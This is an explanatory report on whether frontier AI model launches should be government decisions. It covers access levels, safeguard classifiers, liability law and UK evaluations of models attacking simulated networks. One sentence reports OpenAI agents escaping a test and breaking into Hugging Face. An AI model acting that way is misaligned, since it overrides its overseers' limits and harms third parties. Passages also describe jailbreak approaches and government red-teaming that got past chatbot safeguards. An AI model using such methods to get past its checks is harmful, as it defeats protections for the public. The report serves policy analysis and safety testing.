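# Frontier AI Model Launches as a National Security Question

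## Frontier models, dual use and the ways a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build these models and sell access to them, mostly to people who want help with writing, programming, research or office work. The same models can also find software flaws that an attacker could exploit and help with parts of weapons work, so governments take an interest in how companies release them. A release is any step that lets more people use a model, whether a few partners or everyone, and a launch is the release that opens it to the general public. Since 2024, the United States has had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that give it access to major new models before release. In 2026 it went further, asking OpenAI to limit a launch and using export control law against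 two Anthropic models.

### From training to a service

A model begins with a training run. The developer passes an enormous quantity of text through a neural network, and a program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the network is good at predicting what comes next. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defined a weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model" that helps determine the model's output. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, launched on 9 June 2026, the training material combined public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. A second stage, post-training, then shaped the result into an assistant that behaves the way the company wants.

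The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable computers can run the model without anyone's permission. Developers who sell access therefore keep the file on servers that they or a cloud company control. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back. Most people do this in an app or on a website. Businesses more often use an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests, so a model can work inside a bank's help desk or a programmer's editor.

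### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers teach the model to refuse such requests during post-training, and add other safeguards outside the model. Anthropic put classifiers in front of Fable 5. These are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. Another classifier covers work on building rival frontier models. When a classifier fires in the app, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In the API, the default is a refusal with a reason, and the customer's programmers decide what happens next. Monitoring works more slowly. Anthropic keeps records of traffic and looks for misuse that only shows up across many requests.

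As Anthropic admitted at launch, these classifiers also flag harmless requests. They flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the company had chosen to route most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to the weaker model.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by wrapping a request in fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly any forbidden request. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, tried to get past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that they succeeded with all four in less than 12 hours of testing each, obtaining usable information for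 a bombing from two of the services and for an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. The services refused some requests and suspended some accounts. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials to compare the services, and its investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience. The tests are good evidence that patient people can get past consumer safeguards, but weak evidence of how much the models added to what those people could have found anyway.

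### The public bodies involved

Five government bodies recur in disputes over releases.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence agency. It describes two missions: gathering foreign intelligence from communications, and protecting the government's national security systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the cyber defence of civilian federal systems and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.
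- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates the export of sensitive goods and technologies, in the University of Washington's short definition.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar testing for the British government.

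The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to the page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's newer term for AI, and the NSA also has a *Super Intelligence Security Center*.

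Neither testing body can order a company to do anything. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that UK AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, and judged that it also had more influence within its own government. CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

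### Five levels of access

After training a model, a developer can choose among several levels of access, up to letting anyone run it. These levels differ in who can use the model, how much of that use the developer can see, and whether anyone can revoke access.

| Level | Who can use the model | What the developer can see | Can access be withdrawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the company | Staff | Everything it chooses to log | Yes, at once |
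| Government testers | Officials at bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI | Depends on whose machines run the test | Usually; it depends on the terms if the government runs the model itself |
| Trusted partners | Organisations that the developer has vetted | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps them | Yes, customer by customer |
| Public, through a hosted service | Anyone who signs up or pays | Requests and answers, for as long as it keeps them | Yes, for everyone at once |
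| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the file | Nothing that happens on other people's machines | No |

A model can be in extensive use before its release, as Anthropic's new model was among the company's own staff. Anthropic also kept a version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because its testers needed to see the model's full abilities. The developer controls both versions unless somebody steals the weights. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated and well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological capabilities. It added that it did not think such states were prioritising the attempt, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

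Government testers often get more access to a model than the public does. CAISI said in its May 2026 statement that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, that its agreements allow testing in classified settings, and that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It is unclear how much a company learns about a classified test of its own model, though presumably not much. Private evaluators test models at about the same stage. METR, a research group that measures how well models work autonomously, tested Anthropic's model before launch.

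Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second route for government access. It created the category of "covered frontier model" for models whose cyber capability passes a classified threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days with such a model before any other trusted partner gets it, and to select those partners together with the government. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence. Its detailed framework was still unpublished in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*), so outsiders could not tell which models the order covered.

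Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before the public, usually to defend software or infrastructure. For the developer, this level of release is much like a public service with few customers, since the weights stay on the same servers. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of traffic to its strongest models, for both partners and ordinary business customers, even when they use the model through another company's platform. It has promised to use the records only for safety and to log every time an employee opens them.

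A company can switch off a hosted model that is open to the public. Anthropic did this to two models in June 2026, within days of launching them, after a government order. But withdrawal only stops future requests. A customer who has spent a week asking a model about flaws in a program keeps the answers, and a rival that has collected enough answers can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Anthropic said it had already caught large-scale attempts at this, which is why distillation is on its list of blocked uses.

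A developer cannot shut off access to a model once its weights are public. After the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, anyone with the hardware could run it unobserved. Classifiers like those that guard Fable 5 offer no protection here, because they run on the developer's servers and users have no reason to install them. The published weights retain any refusals the developer trained into them, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals with further training. A developer can also publish weights without going through any of the earlier levels.

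### Two senses of dual use

In export law, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military uses. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave the examples of sensors, lasers and avionics. These all fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some forty countries coordinate their export controls, and the Service saw Executive Order 14409 as treating advanced AI in a similar way. In research policy, "dual use" describes knowledge that can be used either to protect people or to harm them. Anthropic described this second kind of dual use when it wrote that the same queries could be beneficial from a security professional or biologist and dangerous from a malicious actor. Its example was the new model's ability to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's shell. Biologists use these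 shells to carry gene therapies into cells, but the same predictive ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

A software flaw can illustrate dual use in both the research-policy and export-law senses. Suppose a model reads the code of a program that thousands of hospitals run, and finds a place where the program fails to check the length of an incoming message. A message that is too long overwrites memory that the program needs for something else. The model then writes a message that triggers the flaw. The program's maintainers can use that message to confirm that the flaw is real and to test their repair, but a criminal can use it to break into every hospital that has not yet installed the patch. This potential for both benefit and harm makes the finding dual use in the research-policy sense. It is also dual use in the export-law sense, because a military cyber unit can use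 it to enter a foreign network.

Whether a use is military or civilian does not determine whether it is protective or harmful. An army that uses a model to patch its own supply software is using it for protection, while a gang that uses one to lock a hospital's files for ransom does harm with no military purpose. A rule that restricts only foreign or military customers would not cover the gang if it is domestic. Filtering based only on the request may not separate the army's maintainer from the gang, because both may type the same words.

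Federal definitions have not settled on one sense of "dual use". The 2023 executive order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly trained model that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. It listed help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automated cyberattacks, and evasion of human control. Because it lists harms, the definition is closer to the sense used in research policy than to the one in export law. It applied even if the developer supplied the model with safeguards.

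### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a model, with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with its classifiers on. Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber classifiers lifted, went to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that defend critical software. Both cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). In more than 95% of Fable sessions no classifier fired, and Anthropic said the two versions performed effectively the same in those sessions. The company also planned to give selected biologists a third version, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. In September it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as another such pair.

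So the office assistant and the restricted security tool are the same model, and they differ in software that the company can set for each customer. How much that difference matters depends on how well the classifiers work. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade the safeguards. Participants in an outside bug bounty did try, and found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief first testing window. Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

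For most customers, the product seems to be the weights plus the safeguards, and someone who asks Fable 5 for an exploit and gets Opus 4.8 instead has not received a useful security tool. But a thief who takes the weights can run them without the safeguards. The safeguards did not help Anthropic in June either. When the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, the company disabled both versions, with and without the classifiers, for all users, TechCentral reported.

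## Why a launch is usually treated as a product decision, and where that stops working

Companies can launch most software without anyone's permission, and the United States has largely treated AI model launches as the same kind of product decision. The company tests the model, decides which safeguards it needs and picks the date. If the model harms someone, the remedies come afterwards. Victims can sue for damages under liability law, state and federal officials can sue over false promises or unfair practices under consumer protection law, and the company can recall the model to withdraw or repair it, either voluntarily or on an official's order.

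In Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the American approach to computing "much more ex-post and responsive in character". David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", wants to keep it that way. In September 2026 he argued that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He expected a company to face massive product liability over a cyberattack (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Constantin pointed out that Europe had already chosen liability, under strict rules that start on 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, victims have to show that a defective product hurt them, but not that the company was careless.

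### The case for leaving it to the company

The company knows its model better than anyone outside. Its staff have usually worked with it for some time before launch, and afterwards they see how customers and attackers behave. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody can work out good safeguards without this experience. He found some of the limits on Claude Fable 5 much too tight, and thought real use would have let Anthropic loosen them without making the model less safe. Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted in Politico that officials could do better in a laboratory. He said a general-purpose model is used in too many settings to test in advance, so official approval would create a false sense of security.

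Delay also hurts people who would have used the model well. Compilers, which turn a programmer's text into a running program, also work for people who write malware, and operating systems run on criminals' laptops. Developers can release both without asking permission because nearly everyone who uses them has a legitimate purpose. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University gave fuzzers as a closer parallel in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Fuzzers are programs that bombard software with malformed input until something breaks. For years they have found flaws at a scale that no human can match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

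According to Ball, each week of delay also costs a developer money, because developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. He also expected officials who have no written safety standard to answer "no" every time. That seems plausible, because the public would blame an official for approving a model that caused a disaster, but nobody would notice the flaws that a delayed model might have found. Ball had an obvious interest in the matter, though he also called the government's security concerns serious.

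Some defenders of the product view add that the market punishes careless companies. Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of self-driving cars in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and fell behind. But Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator revoked its licence, as they acknowledged, so the example supports relying on the market and a regulator together.

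### What American courts have treated as a product

Product liability can constrain launches only if courts accept that a model is a product. Courts have long hesitated to treat any software as a product, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* suggested that this was changing. In that case, a mother sued Google and the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and on 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the case proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explained that the court accepted the app as a product as long as the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions inside it.

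The decision might affect more than chatbot apps. The mother alleged that Google had helped to build its models into the app and that this had made the app defective. Goldman (2025) wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court's discussion had implications for any company that supplies a model for someone else's software. But the court had only decided that the suit could continue. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

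Survivors and relatives of victims of the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged part in the attack. The company said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, as reported by Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In late November it was still asking the court to dismiss amended versions of the claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product complicates the product view of launches. If it succeeds, strict product liability will not constrain the company's launches,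 and plaintiffs will have to rely on negligence and other claims.

State officials have mostly avoided the question by suing over what companies promise. Texas sued under its deceptive trade practices act, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing its dangers, according to The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). At least eight states had sued over ChatGPT by mid-November, when California sued instead over a July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that the state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers harm to the public at large.

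California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The attorney general spoke of 80 known incidents, which would total $200,000 if a court counted each as one violation. A court could count differently, but the profits and the court order probably matter more than the penalties. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

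### The argument that a company should not decide alone

People who want governments involved before some launches argue roughly as follows:

1. Some capabilities of frontier models matter to the security of the state.
2. When someone misuses them, much of the harm falls on people who bought nothing from the company.
3. A user does this harm on purpose, and the legal tests for a product defect fit that badly.
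4. The company lacks secret information about threats, and it could not pay for a loss on a national scale.
5. Some releases cannot be recalled.

So the company alone should not decide when to release models with these capabilities, or to whom. This argument does not settle who else should be involved, or whether they should have a veto or only a chance to prepare.

### Capabilities that matter to the state

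The security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have jointly warned that AI models can break into systems and networks autonomously. Schneier, in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, found the warning more measured than the headlines about it, and its advice mostly standard. Sacks's view is better evidence of the risk because he opposes requiring government approval for models. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he described Anthropic's Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", even though he also said that an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US drug regulator, could erase the country's lead of six to nine months.

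Narayanan and Kapoor accept that attackers will find models useful, but they deny that this makes AI special. They argue that bioterrorists will use a language model much as they use the internet, where information about bioweapons is already available, so controls should go on dangerous materials and equipment. In cybersecurity, they argue, the world has already adapted to fuzzers, automated tools with a superhuman ability to find software flaws.

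The journalist Derek Thompson admired that essay but asked what would follow if it were wrong. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he raised the prospect of models that build better models, for which he saw no precedent in earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects to the essay's logic, arguing that gradual early effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies. Both replies depend heavily on forecasts. The comparison with fuzzers also has a more ordinary weakness, because a skilled person usually still has to turn the crash a fuzzer reports into an attack, whereas a model that also writes the attack removes most of that work.

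In their 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that an attacker does not have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's economic effects. They grant that viruses and worms upset the balance between attack and defence for a while in the early years of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Their original essay excludes military AI from its discussion of arms races because military AI involves classified capabilities, and much of an intelligence agency's interest in a flaw-finding model presumably lies in that area. The premise therefore holds, but it only gives governments a reason to care about a launch and does not show that holding a model back would help.

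### Victims who bought nothing

A hospital that loses its files to ransomware may never have bought anything from the company whose model wrote the malware. The company's paying customers are happy with the product, so they have no reason to leave.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an old problem with known remedies. Steamboat operators, meatpackers and garment manufacturers all pushed the costs of poor safety onto other people until regulation made them bear those costs. In their view, inspections and liability can do the same for AI. *Garcia*-style claims need not be limited to customers, since *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that developers may also owe a duty of care to third parties.

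But a victim has to know whom to sue. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport, where investigators can fairly easily trace a crash to a product, with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the platforms caused. An AI-assisted cyberattack looks more like the social media case. A hospital hit by ransomware sees the malware and the ransom note, but not the conversation in which somebody got a model to write the code. The developer of a hosted model may have a record of that conversation, but the hospital would first have to work out which developer to ask.

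An invented example shows what happens when the company ignores such losses. Suppose that launching a month early would earn a company $100 million. Suppose also that the early launch, before utilities and hospitals have patched their systems, adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of an attack that costs other people $40 billion. The expected cost to them is

0.005 × $40 billion = $200 million,

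which is twice what the company gains. A company that counts only its own revenue launches anyway. If the added chance is 0.1 points, the expected cost falls to $40 million and the early launch is worth it. The two sides balance at 0.25 points.

Nobody can measure the chance of such an attack that finely. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation as a guide to policy because AI risk has neither a useful set of similar past events nor a precise model to base estimates on, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Here, changing the estimate by a factor of five reverses the conclusion. The calculation also leaves out the model's value to customers and the attacks that defenders might have prevented with it during the month, either of which could justify launching even at 0.5 points. These are good reasons not to let one official's estimate settle the matter,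 but they apply equally to the company's estimate, and whoever picks a launch date is acting on some estimate, even if they never state it.

### Harm that a user does on purpose

Neither a car's maker nor its driver wants the brakes to fail, but a model that writes a working exploit on request is doing something security professionals pay for. American courts mostly judge a design by weighing its risks against its usefulness, and some also consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, according to *Operational Agency* (2026). Consumer expectations are little help when the consumer is an attacker who got what he wanted. Weighing risk against usefulness works better, but the dispute is then mostly about the safeguards around the model.

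Product law does cover some misuse. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer is generally not responsible for misuse it could not reasonably have foreseen. Any developer, however, can foresee that people will ask a chatbot for malware. *Operational Agency* argues that easily circumvented safeguards are an unreasonable design if the company could have built stronger ones. It adds that an AI system's own risk assessments could give a court the probability and size of a loss, which lawyers otherwise have to guess. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* anticipates the defence that a jailbreaker's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. It would allow that defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, so that companies could not build weak safeguards and then rely on it.

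This would probably make careless companies more careful. But a foreign intelligence service is about as sophisticated as any jailbreaker a developer will face, and under that rule the developer would not be liable if it succeeded, so liability would have the least effect in the cases that worry governments most.

Because misuse depends on the user's intent, Narayanan and Kapoor look for defenses entirely outside the model, and would rather improve email filters, browsers and staff training. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or phishing, because only the attacker knows the rest of the plan. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that nobody can practically prevent misuse by sophisticated users. In the reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that limiting releases is unfair because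 it burdens the toolmaker and its honest customers, not the criminal. They cite a bill that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, but Congress eventually narrowed it to people who knowingly aided a crime.

They are probably right about what a model can infer from a request. But a company that chooses its customers can find out more, such as whether a person who asks for exploits really works on a hospital's security team. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention. The two sides disagree less about a short, selective delay than their essays' titles suggest.

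### What a company cannot know or pay for

An intelligence service may know that a foreign group is looking for a way into a particular water system but be unable to tell a model developer. Even Chilson, who opposes approval, told Politico that companies do not always know what the government knows about adversaries or its own systems, and concluded that voluntary testing was a good idea. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also preferred early advice to a veto, and thought that CISA should have had Mythos early enough to coordinate the defence of critical infrastructure.

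That objection is hard to answer. Officials' secret information is a reason for them to see a model before launch, and perhaps for the company to listen to them, but it does not by itself justify letting them block the launch. Officials lack knowledge too. Ball wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI. The case for a veto is stronger when a company has heard a warning and has a financial reason to ignore it.

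Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. In the invented example, a company that had to compensate every victim in full would face an expected bill of $200 million and would wait. If it could pay at most $10 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill would be 0.5% of that, or $50 million. That is less than the $100 million it would earn, so it would launch. The expected bill would match the gain only if the company could pay $20 billion. Liability deters even less when attacks are hard to trace. If victims could identify the responsible developer in only one case out of ten, the expected bill for a company able to pay in full would fall from $200 million to $20 million.

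Insurance fills only part of this gap. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but that expectation does not extend to catastrophic losses. The paper favours strict but limited liability for developers in a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. A limit would make the risk easier to insure, but victims or taxpayers would bear any losses above it.

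Some lawyers think tougher liability would do more harm than good. JURIST quoted John McGinnis of Northwestern University, who argued that courts cannot know enough to weigh the full effects of strict liability, and that it could discourage systems whose benefits are large but hard to see. The worry is serious for everyday harms, where a court sees the injured plaintiff but not the thousands of people the system helped. It is less persuasive for a loss that would bankrupt the company, because bankruptcy already lets the company escape part of the cost. In September, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

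### Releases that cannot be recalled

A car recall works because the danger is in the car, so replacing the faulty part removes it. Switching off a hosted AI model leaves attackers with any exploits they already have, and nobody can recall open weights.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that holding a model back achieves little, because openly available models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. A policy that relies on one chokepoint also fails all at once if someone steals the weights or finds a cheaper way to train. They would focus instead on resilience, through better patching, bug bounties for schools and hospitals, and screening synthetic DNA orders. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses.

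Defensive measures help more if someone has time to carry them out. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that testing a model before release could give defenders time to prepare, and a few months is a long time for the maintainers of a program with a known flaw. The delay helps much less if defenders do not get the model during those months, or if a hospital that uses the program does not install the patch.

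### Medicines, and approval before sale

Even if a model is a consumer product, it might still need approval before launch. Medicines are consumer products, and in the United States a company cannot sell a new one until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Kevin Hassett, an official in the Trump administration, made this comparison in May 2026 when he said that future models should reach the public only after developers had proven them safe, "just like an FDA drug", Politico reported.

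The comparison with drugs shows that approval and a consumer market can coexist, but it is a poor guide to what a reviewer of models should test. The FDA mainly assesses whether a drug is safe and effective when patients take the right dose for the right illness. A manufacturer does not have to prove that nobody could use the pills to poison someone. For a frontier model, the national security concern is almost entirely about deliberate misuse of that kind.

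Hostile use is also harder to test for. A side effect that appears in one in a thousand patients during a trial will probably appear about as often in similar patients afterwards. But once someone finds a jailbreak that testers missed and posts it online, other people may be able to use it successfully every time. Opioids are a closer match because people divert them on purpose. The United States adds a second set of controls on who may prescribe and dispense them. The equivalent for models would be a rule about who gets access.

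Requiring approval for models also raises a legal problem that requiring approval for pills does not. The First Amendment forbids most prior restraint, which means requiring the government's permission before someone can express something. Thierer thought officials might be able to regulate some aspects of a model's safety without affecting speech, but that at some point their rules might affect it. The Florida court's distinction between an app's design and the ideas inside it could become relevant here, although the court drew it for a different purpose. A rule requiring a company to check who its customers are before lifting the cyber safeguards would probably be easier to defend than a rule about what the model may tell them.

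## What tests show about dangerous uses

Marginal uplift is the extra harm that a model makes possible beyond what people could already do with the best alternative:

marginal uplift = harm with the model − harm with the best available alternative

A model can score high on a test and still provide little uplift. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, and a new model would give 900 of them a correct written plan. Suppose also that 880 of those 900 could have got an equally good plan from a search engine and an older model, and that only 1 in 100 people with a plan can obtain the materials and go through with it. The new model would then raise the expected number of attacks from 8.8 to 9, a marginal uplift of 0.2 attacks, despite its 90% score. If only 100 people could have got a good plan without the new model, the same score would mean a rise from 1 attack to 9.

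Uplift also depends on the user. A model that gives a teenager a new ability may only speed up the work of a military hacking unit that has its own experts. The baseline also changes with every launch. If five launches in a row each make two more attacks possible, a reviewer who compares each model only with the one before it will find a small uplift every time and miss the total of ten.

Most published tests measure whether a model can do a dangerous task, and few measure what a person could do without the model. The evidence is best for cyberattacks because a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network without hurting anyone.

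### Attacks on simulated networks

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5 that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. The tests began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges, and that no model could complete any of them before April 2025.

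These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attack combines many. UK AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The Last Ones is a range that imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

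In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts on one range and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5. The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, Cooling Tower, where the earlier version had never succeeded. Both versions had the same name, so a government that tests a model only once may test a weaker version than customers eventually get.

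The Last Ones is easier than a real target because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access. A success rate of 30% could still be enough for a criminal who does not care which company he robs. If he tried five equally weak networks and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A 30% success rate would be much less useful to a spy who needs to get into one particular network unnoticed.

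UK AISI has also estimated how quickly these abilities grow. It rates each task in a separate set by the time a human expert would need, then finds the longest task length at which a model still succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

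Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both of UK AISI's trends, but the tasks could not measure by how much. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. To keep results comparable over the years, UK AISI also limits how much text a model can process per task, which understates what the newest models can do. Every version of the estimate shows rapid growth, but I would put much less weight on any particular doubling time.

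UK AISI's next range was meant to be much harder. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional research company, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. A model must recover an administrator's credential for the research part of the network without hints. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that UK AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026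 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This was still a simulation, and a setup error made it easier than UK AISI intended, because the models could reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) listed other limits:

- UK AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated defences, but no security team to respond to an attack.
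- A Windows feature that helps to protect credentials was off, which may matter when the goal is to recover one.
- The network had no cloud services, real users or old systems, unlike most companies' networks.

UK AISI also did not measure uplift, which is how much the models would help a human attacker.

Some of these differences make real networks easier to attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. An old, unpatched hospital system that nobody monitors at night is probably easier to attack than Zero Energy.

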